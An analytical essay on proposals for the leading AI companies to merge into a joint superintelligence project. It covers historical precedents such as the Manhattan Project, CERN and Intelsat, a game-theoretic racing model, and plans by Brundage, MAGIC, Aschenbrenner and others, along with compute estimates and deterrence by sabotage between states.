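# A joint superintelligence project and the simulation of alternative futures

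## The two proposals and the terms they use

A joint superintelligence project is a proposed programme in which the companies that build the most advanced AI would stop competing and together develop superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Supporters often compare it with the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. A linked proposal is that the programme would use the superintelligence to simulate many possible futures, compare how they turn out, and guide civilisation towards the best of them.

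No standard text sets out both ideas as one programme. Proposals for joint projects come mostly from people who work on AI governance and national security. The idea of simulating society has a separate history among people who build computer models of economies and populations, though some AI developers share the interest, among them Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Put together, the two ideas amount to three claims:

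1. AI developers should pool their work.
2. People should use the resulting AI to steer civilisation.
3. Simulation can show which way to steer.

A person need not accept all three, and could want the companies to merge simply to prevent accidents, while leaving the direction of society to elections and markets. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggests that major governments could set up a project "that many current efforts become part of", citing safety and the smooth integration of the technology into society. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading American companies will "voluntarily" merge under government direction (the quotation marks are his). He cites national defence and espionage as reasons.

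Steering does not require a merger either. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists ways to improve civilisation's long-run course, such as working out what rights AIs should have and making better collective decisions. It treats keeping options open as a separate aim. A finance ministry that models a new tax is already using simulation to choose a policy, without superintelligence.

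Some people reject the first step and regard the rest as a distraction. *Aligned to whom?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues for an international ban on superintelligence. It advises world leaders to separate the question of whether to rush ahead from the question of what they would do with a safe superintelligence. This is sound advice even for readers who do not want a ban, because people easily mistake a good answer to one question for an answer to the other.

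### AI terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Definitions vary in detail. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) defines it as AI that equals the most capable humans at "essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks", which leaves out work that nobody pays for. Superintelligence requires greater ability than AGI, though Aschenbrenner expects it to follow soon after.

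Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It is expensive enough that Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. A perfectly aligned system could still serve bad aims, so solving alignment would not settle how to steer civilisation. A race is competition in which each developer cuts precautions for fear that another will finish first, whether or not any rival is actually close.

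Frontier developers are the companies or state bodies that build the most capable models of their time. In December 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba some months behind. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of task that their models complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

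The three leaders have begun to cooperate, but not to merge. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the companies have in mind something like the American self-regulatory body that oversees brokers and investment firms. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that the companies had been working together for several weeks, and that their worries about antitrust law had made many people suspect ulterior motives. A standards body would give competitors common rules. A joint project would be a much larger step, because the companies would share staff, chips, models and decisions.

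### Three projects that proposals borrow from

Forethought notes that earlier writers usually model a joint project on the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, and suggests Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, as a neglected alternative. The choice matters because the three had very different owners, and their results went to very different people.

**The Manhattan Project** grew out of uranium research that the US government first funded in February 1940, with $6,000. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history, traces how fear of a German bomb turned this research into an industry. The Army established the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 and put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, in command the next month. President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants in December. When the managers could not tell which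 of four methods of making bomb material would work, they backed all four, then dropped one and took the other three to full scale without pilot plants. By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people, many of whom learned from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima what they had been making.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a lower total, $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. More than four fifths of the money went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, received about 4 per cent.

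American taxpayers funded the project without knowing it. The Bill of Rights Institute's *The Manhattan Project* describes how the government hid the expense from Congress inside the War Department's appropriations. Roosevelt made the final decisions. A Top Policy Group of five (the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff and two science administrators) ranked below him, followed by a smaller Military Policy Committee and then Groves. Gosling counts secrecy as an "overwhelming advantage" because it let these men make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics. That freedom accounts for some of the project's speed.

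The project also had a junior partner, Britain. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which the Atomic Archive reproduces, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool "all available British and American brains and resources". They created a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian. But the agreement let the American president set the terms on which Britain would share in any commercial benefits after the war.

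Britain did badly out of this. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, recounts the quarrel that followed. Prime Minister Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was entitled to American help with its new programme. President Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation", a phrase in the document both men had signed in November 1945, covered basic science but not plant design. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then restricted what the United States could share.

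So the result went to the US government. The Army had it first and dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947. The American monopoly lasted until the Soviet test of 1949. Gosling adds two facts relevant to anyone using this model: Soviet intelligence had been receiving information from inside the project since the summer of 1942, and the Germans, whose progress had justified the haste, were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start.

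**CERN** is very different. Twelve states, including France, West Germany, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia, signed its founding convention in Paris in 1953, and the organisation came into being on 29 September 1954, according to CERN's *The European Council for Nuclear Research is born*. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) confines CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", essentially on high-energy particles. It forbids any involvement in military work and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

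CERN's member states pay roughly in proportion to national income. For 2026, CERN lists 25 members and contributions of 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany, the United Kingdom and France together pay nearly half. A council makes decisions, and each state has one vote, so Estonia, which pays 0.17 per cent of the budget, formally has as much say as Germany, which pays 20 per cent. Most matters need a simple majority, but budgets, new programmes and the appointment of a director-general need two thirds. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

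CERN publishes its results for everyone, but an AI project that followed this rule to the letter would release its model weights and so give the model to every rival. In a paper for a 2023 course on AI governance, Darryl Wright complained that some calls for a "CERN for AI" are vague, and that it is unclear whether they aim to make AI safer or more capable.

**Intelsat** was a business, founded under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (published in the UK Foreign Office's Treaty Series in 1966). The agreement took effect in August 1964 between the United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought, whose history I follow here, stresses that the United States could have built the system alone. It wanted partners because it was losing the space race to the Soviet Union and hoped that a shared network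 would win friends in developing countries.

Members put up the capital in proportion to their expected use of the system. The American money came through Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962. Comsat raised $200 million by selling shares to telephone carriers and the public. It also managed the system at first and hired other firms to build the satellites.

Voting power also depended on use. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the vote, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members, so the United States could block any decision but could not make important ones alone. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The allies accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. The permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American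 vote at 40 per cent and began to move management away from Comsat. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), in Dipublico's text, allowed a government to sign the operating agreement itself or designate a telecommunications body to do so.

Members received satellite service, a return on their capital and free access to the inventions and technical data. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in time for the 1969 moon landing. Cheaper competitors, including fibre-optic cables, later weakened its position, and its members privatised it in 2001. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) bases a proposal for AGI on Intelsat's voting system.

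All three are analogies. Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned that treating AI like the Manhattan Project, the most famous of the three, could backfire (Fortune, 2025).

### Four ways of looking ahead

It is hard to assess the claim that simulation can show which way to steer without knowing what kind of looking ahead its supporters mean. Suppose a government is considering a 25 per cent tax on AI chips and wants to know how it would affect sales. All the numbers below are invented.

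A forecast is a stated probability that an event will happen, which someone can later score. An example is "If the tax takes effect in January 2028, there is a 70 per cent chance that companies will buy fewer AI chips that year than in 2027." One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the tax takes effect, this forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if purchases fall and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if they do not, and a lower score is better. If the government drops the tax, the forecast cannot be scored. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to compare alternative futures, because only one of them will happen.

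A scenario is a detailed story of how events could unfold, with no claim that it is the likely one. For example, a tax passes, a large developer builds its next data centre abroad, a chip maker cuts its prices to keep its customers at home, and the treasury collects half of what it expected. This can't be marked right or wrong as a forecast can. It is useful because it makes officials think about data centres abroad before they write the law.

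A simulation is a computer model that runs forward in time from given starting conditions and rules. The rule at its heart might be very simple:

Q = Q₀ × (1 + t)^(−e)

Here Q₀ is the number of chips that companies would buy without the tax, t is the tax rate, and e is the strength of buyers' response to price. If buyers bear the whole tax and e is 1, a 25 per cent tax cuts sales by 20 per cent. A more ambitious version would be an agent-based model, in which many companies each follow their own rules and their purchases add up to the total. Some researchers now use language-model agents, simulated people whose answers or actions come from a large language model. A more detailed model is not necessarily more accurate, so it still needs validation, which means checking its output against real events that the modellers did not use to build it, such as sales in a country that has already taxed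 chips.

Exploratory modelling starts from the admission that nobody knows e. The modeller runs the same simulation under many assumptions and looks for a policy that does tolerably well in most of them. With two tax rates and three values of e, the fall in sales comes out as follows:

| Tax rate | Weak response (e = 0.5) | Middling response (e = 1) | Strong response (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7% | 13% | 24% |
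| 25% | 11% | 20% | 36% |

Suppose the government wants sales to fall by at least 5 per cent but thinks a fall of more than 30 per cent would wreck the industry. An official who relies on the middle estimate might well choose the higher tax, because it reduces sales more and looks safe. An official who considers all three columns will choose the lower tax, because only that one keeps the fall within these limits in every column. The second official makes no prediction, but must still decide which values of e to test and how large a fall is too large.

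## The case for AI companies pooling their work

People who want the leading AI companies to merge mostly argue that it would be safer, largely because it would leave more time for testing. A company with a rival close behind loses ground whenever it holds a model back for another month of tests, while a project with no close rival could run those tests without losing its lead.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, makes the fullest case in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He compares AI development to a world in which each builder has to put up a building alone. Builders lack the time and skill to do this well, but the law, or mistrust between countries, keeps them from teaming up. Some award-winning architects in this world think that a mistake could kill everyone.

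He gives two practical reasons to pool. First, the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each work for only one project, which may not be the one with the most capable model. Second, a project with a long lead can slow down when safety work needs more time, because smaller rivals could not catch up even if they ignored safety.

He also argues on moral grounds that because everyone on Earth bears the risk of superintelligence, the people who build it should answer to everyone and share the benefits. This is a good reason to make developers accountable but hardly a reason to merge them, since a merged company could still be accountable to nobody.

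The practical case depends on the claim that rivalry gives developers an incentive to be careless, and that they would be careful if they had fewer rivals. A short 2013 paper shows when this would be true.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

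Suppose a careful team has a capability of 0.9 and sets its safety at 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.1. A rival has a capability of 0.6 but sets its safety at 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.3. The rival wins, and the world faces a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the two teams merged, they would have nobody to beat and could set their safety at 1.

The careful team in this example could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. To find one, they assume that a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

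Take the same two teams, and assume that each knows the other's capability. The stronger team leads by 0.3. In equilibrium it wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the hostility:

s = 0.3 / e

If e is 0.5, the stronger team sets s at 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent risk. The weaker team could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.3 too. Letting the stronger team win gives it 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, so it has no reason to cut that far. If e is 1, the stronger team lowers s to 0.3. The risk is again 70 per cent, although this time the stronger team wins. If e is 0.3 or less, the stronger team takes full precautions.

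In the paper's model, the most capable team wins in every equilibrium, so the danger comes from what the leader does to stay in front rather than from a reckless outsider overtaking it.

Armstrong and colleagues also let capability vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. With µ at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

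| Teams | Hostility (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lower in every column when there are fewer teams, and the authors conclude that the best way to reduce the number is to encourage groups to merge. Less hostility between teams also always lowers risk, and the authors list joint projects among the ways to reduce hostility, so a merger could lower risk both by reducing the number of teams and by making them less hostile.

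As an exception, having fewer teams can increase the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Weak teams then take the risks, because strong teams expect to win anyway, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With hostility at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from five teams to two raises the risk from 1.3 per cent to 3 per cent. Both figures are low, so the exception matters little in the most dangerous cases.

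Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were close to this state, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers today are much closer to the last column, where capabilities are public, since evaluators such as METR publish what the leading models can do. Companies that cooperate by comparing progress but go on competing could therefore end up cutting more corners than before. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and so to reach agreement.

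### Where the model is weak

In the model, a team can make its system completely safe by choosing a safety level of 1. Nobody building superintelligence has that option, and Brundage himself writes that nobody has fully solved either safety or security. A merger could remove a motive for cutting corners, but the merged team might still not know how to build superintelligence safely.

The model also assumes that delay has no downside, so a lone team gains nothing from speed and takes full precautions. A real joint project would still face some pressure to hurry, from investors who want a return, politicians who want a result before the next election, and patients who want a cure.

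The model also makes the doubtful assumption that each unit of precaution reduces capability by exactly one unit. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, under the heading *AI arms race*, one reader objected that teams may need some safety to be effective in the real world. This is surely right about everyday reliability, since customers will not keep an assistant that deletes their files. It is less convincing about rare catastrophes, because a company can neglect those for years without losing customers.

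The model also assumes a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, developers release one AI system after another, and a company that is behind can also have an accident. These differences strengthen the case for merging, provided that the merger includes the careless companies.

A merger of the American leaders would also leave Chinese developers outside, so the fair comparison is between, say, five teams and two. In the table, two teams at full hostility still face a risk of at least 50 per cent. But the merged team might also have a longer lead. When every team knows where the others stand, the leader's precautions increase in proportion to its lead, so a merger that doubled the lead would double the precautions, up to the maximum, which is the breathing room Brundage describes.

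The percentages can't be trusted because they depend on invented units. It is more believable that close rivals who dislike each other will take more risks than a developer with a comfortable lead.

### From a promise to a plan

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

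The promise leaves OpenAI to judge for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close that rival is to success, and to settle the terms case by case. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, on the grounds that advocacy alone would have too little effect, so a company that followed it faithfully would keep racing until it conceded to a rival.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes reporting that Dario Amodei gave Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a ranked list of safety demands that included keeping the clause. Amodei later left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic.

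The promise remains in OpenAI's Charter, which was still on the company's website in late June 2026. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, also lists the promise as kept, along with the rest of the Charter. But OpenAI's newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), does not repeat it. Altman expects only "periods" in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts before it goes further, and a company could then resume the race.

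In OpenAI's 2023 post on governing superintelligence, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had already proposed measures that did not depend on one company's goodwill. They suggested either a joint project set up by governments or an agreed limit on how much AI capability may grow each year. They also called for an international authority with powers of inspection, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. They thought it impractical to stop people from developing superintelligence, because even a global surveillance regime might fail to prevent it.

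*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing (the suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations), and cloud companies would have to block larger runs. Members would also keep a register of advanced chips and deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or cheated.

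Work inside MAGIC would go slowly. Researchers would first redesign models of existing ability, which meant GPT-4 at the time of the proposal, until they could prove them safe, and only then make them more capable. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in separate compartments, on computers cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. The proposal names Singapore as a possible site. The first products would be tools for narrow scientific problems, such as finding a cure for cancer, and every member state would share them.

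MAGIC is the only one of these proposals that would reduce the number of teams in the racing model to one. A related paper, *Taking control* (2023), argues that with a global cap on compute, MAGIC could do its research without being drawn into a race. The plan requires a worldwide ban that governments would have to negotiate and police, and Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether they could. They also admit that compute will become a poorer guide to capability as developers learn to do more with less of it. They propose to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring more and more ordinary computing under the ban.

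Brundage would let a lead build up instead of creating one by law. His "CERN for AI" begins with a small coalition of companies and countries and proceeds in four steps:

1. The members design secure chips and build secure data centres together, until nobody can steal a model's weights.
2. They pool safety research, test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, and agree on a plan for going further. The public helps decide how much risk is acceptable, for example whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for the next advance.
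3. They combine chips, engineers and technical secrets to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They distribute the results around the world, mostly as smaller or weaker versions of the best model.

The order of the steps matters because if companies pooled their technical secrets before securing them, a single thief could steal them all, and if they scaled up before they had a safety plan, they would only reach the dangerous part sooner. Brundage admits that pooling would probably speed up progress in the third step, which he calls the most dangerous. Each company knows things that the others do not, and none has most of the world's relevant compute, so a merged project could build something that no member could have built alone. A merger therefore gains time only if its managers use their lead to wait. Brundage is not sure that the plan is the right one, and he says that its biggest obstacle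 is the lack of detail about why companies and countries would join.

He suggests that companies might prefer a joint project to tough regulation or nationalisation, and that smaller countries might join to avoid being shut out of the benefits.

A different group of proposals responds to that last fear. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that "bridge powers", countries that risk depending on either American or Chinese AI, form a partnership to build their own frontier AI. Its precedents are CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a similar plan for Europe, at an estimated cost of €30–35 billion over the first three years. The European Union, member countries and private partners would fund it.

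These plans could make sense for countries that want more bargaining power, but the racing argument does not support them. They would pool the work of countries that are behind and leave the leaders as they are, so if they succeeded, the race would have one more serious competitor. In the racing model, an extra team raises the risk except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability.

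A merger of the leading AI companies also appears in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario with two endings. The LessWrong essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* describes the slowdown ending as one in which a single project takes in DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and cites it as an example of a pause combined with joint development. The essay says this merger is unlikely because the heads of the companies have too much ego.

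### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026 a merger came up in a talk that Altman gave to OpenAI's staff. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he had described three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. Long Yue, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the account to two people familiar with what he said. The three were as follows:

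1. An international body like the IAEA would enforce safety standards on AI developers, who would remain separate.
2. An institution like CERN would merge the main AI companies, or combine what they produce, and supply new models to the countries that take part. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis.
3. The first developer whose AI can improve itself would use the resulting wealth to deprive every rival of chips, or "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

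Pooling was one of the three endgames, but Altman leaned towards the first. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), he said of the third, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He had included it only for completeness, Long reports, and he told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within the next year which path to promote.

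He also told them that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors. This is hard to reconcile with the Charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

The third path, like MAGIC, ends with a single developer, but only after a race. By the time the winner can shut down its rivals, it has already taken whatever risks winning required. Companies that want to merge for safety therefore have to do so before any of them wins the race.

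Hassabis's own remarks are milder than the plan that bears his name, and companies could do everything he describes without merging. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked him whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. He replied "I think so," according to a newsletter by Robert Wright quoted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Hassabis added that he had always dreamed that developers would "maybe collaborate" in a scientific way as AGI came near. In an earlier remark, quoted in *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, he described a CERN for AGI as a way to coordinate safety research.

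OpenAI has since moved further from the idea. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The proposal they were introducing would limit how capable AI may become but leave the companies separate.

### Does a joint laboratory distract from inspection?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that "a CERN for AI" can mean several different projects. If the leading companies paused and merged, the world would probably be safer, but hardly anyone in politics is asking for that. Politicians might instead fund a new public laboratory, probably European, which would start two or three generations behind the leading companies and wouldn't change their behaviour. A centre for safety research could not make anyone use its findings. The paper therefore recommends that campaigners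 ask for an international treaty with red lines (things no developer may do), and then for an inspectorate like the IAEA to check compliance.

The essay supports this order with precedents. The European Union passed its AI Act before settling every technical threshold, and governments tightened the controls on ozone-destroying chemicals in stages. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei have also each called for some form of international oversight, but none is offering to merge his company into a joint one.

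The argument depends on the essay's explicit premise that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will, and that more research would not help much. Supporters of pooling can reply that inspectors need to know what to check for. If nobody knows how to tell whether a superintelligence is safe, regulators could use a treaty to stop developers from building one, but would not know when to let them start again. In its 2023 post, OpenAI called for coordination and inspection as well as research into making superintelligence safe.

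The two programmes also share a good deal of work. MAGIC and a treaty would both require monitoring of chips and large training runs. The first step of Brundage's plan includes tamper-resistant chips and location trackers, which would help inspectors even if no merger followed. He wants governments and companies to improve security urgently in any case.

This reply defends joint research on safety and security, but it does little to justify a new laboratory that is trying to catch up. Someone with one meeting with a minister should ask for a treaty rather than €30 billion for such a laboratory, at least if the aim is safety. The essay would welcome a merger that came with a credible pause, so the disagreement over that version is about whether it could happen.

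### Would a merged laboratory miss more mistakes?

Separate companies hire different people, try different methods and make different mistakes, so one may notice what another has overlooked. Suppose, for illustration, that each team has a one-in-five chance of missing a fatal flaw in a model. If three teams work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If they share training, tools and assumptions, they may all miss the same flaws, and the chance could be nearly 20 per cent. Even Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single centre.

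The strength of this objection depends on how much rival companies check each other's models. According to Brundage, competitors generally cannot test a company's model until it goes on sale, when they get the same access as anyone else. A rival that found a fatal flaw then would be too late, and would have no power to withdraw the product. He expects a joint project to do better because every company's experts could examine every model before release.

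A merged organisation can also have separate teams pursue different approaches. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though they note that this would make secrets harder to keep and the project harder to control. The Manhattan Project similarly backed rival methods of making bomb material.

But the Manhattan Project also shows the limit of having separate teams try different methods. Its teams shared a mistaken fear of a German bomb, and the secrecy that protected the project also kept outsiders from questioning it. A joint AI project would need teams that are free to question its assumptions as well as its engineering, and at least one team would need the power to stop a release.

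## The case for a national project, and how rivals might respond

Hausenloy and colleagues would put a joint project under an international institution, and Brundage under a coalition of companies and countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the United States government to run it. In a chapter of Situational Awareness, he predicts that the project will be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He says he is describing what will happen rather than what should, though he spends most of the chapter arguing that the alternatives are worse.

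Aschenbrenner imagines AI companies, cloud providers and the government forming a joint venture through defence contracts, something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The government would not need to buy the companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. After the most dangerous period, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

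He thinks security alone is reason enough for a government project. If Chinese intelligence made stealing the model weights its top priority, a private company probably could not stop it. Protecting them would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, guarded data centres and help from American intelligence agencies. A theft would also undo the company's work on safety, because everyone would then depend on the thief's precautions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study of how to set up such a programme, goes further, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company.

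The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for this argument because Soviet intelligence infiltrated it despite the Army's extreme secrecy. Government control might make theft harder, but it does not guarantee secrecy.

Aschenbrenner also argues that no CEO should command what would be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in the world. He thinks a private developer of superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and that today even an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

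He is less sure that the government would do the job well. He expects it to start late and clumsily, and he calls its competence perhaps the most important open question. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He also wants Congress to know about the project, unlike in the 1940s, when he says even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. That is true of Harry Truman, vice president in early 1945, but his predecessor, Henry Wallace, sat on the project's Top Policy Group.

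*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay on LessWrong, questions whether a government project is coming by comparing AI with electricity, aerospace and the internet. A commenter replies that those industries had no choke point, while frontier AI needs enormous computing clusters, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium. A choke point makes it easier for a government to take control, but doesn't mean the government will want to.

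### What a national project could afford

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The commission defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds humans in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. It stressed partnership with private companies but gave no specific investment strategy, according to a news report reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*.

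Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what such a programme might buy. Writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, they neither recommended nor predicted a national project. They assumed that the government would gather private computing power into one programme and spend the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. That share was 0.4 per cent for the Manhattan Project, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and 0.8 per cent for Apollo, equivalent to about $244 billion.

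Their calculation for the Apollo level of spending runs as follows:

0.8 × 3.99 × ($244 × 10⁹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The 3.99 represents three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30 per cent more computing every year (1 + 1.3 + 1.69). A dollar's worth of chips performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and a training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. The chips run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations. The result is the total number of operations in the run.

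Berg and Ho based a second estimate on the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. If trends continued, American owners would have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, and they thought a national project could reach it about two years earlier than the existing trend would.

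Most of this money would be spent anyway. The trend in Nvidia's sales already implied that Americans would buy about $230 billion of AI hardware a year, so the project would mainly put the chips under one management. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling them would, by itself, bring scaling forward by about a year. But many of those chips serve paying customers, so a project that took nearly all the chips for 100 days would have to shut down or shrink services that people use.

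Electricity could be a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho suggest. They estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and that 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027 could supply it. The government could speed up construction with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first. But 27 million chips with the power needs of today's H100 servers would draw about 38 gigawatts. Berg and Ho arrive at 7.4 gigawatts by assuming that each year's chips are 40 per cent more efficient and, it seems, that a chip working at 40 per cent of its maximum speed draws 40 per cent of its maximum power. Chips in a training run usually draw much more than that. Without the second assumption, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts, roughly twice the planned capacity.

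Berg and Ho mention other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, such heavy buying could raise prices, and engineers need time for smaller test runs before a very large one. No such project has started, and the end of 2027 is only a year away.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A site that used more electricity than New York City would be hard to hide, and a rival government that found it would have to decide what to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reason in four steps:

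1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that built it and lost control could endanger everyone. Its rivals have reason to fear both outcomes.
2. Rivals therefore spy on each other's AI projects to find out how far they have got.
3. If one state seems to be making a bid for dominance, the others sabotage it. They might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, go on to open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres.
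4. Each government knows that the others can do this, so none makes the bid.

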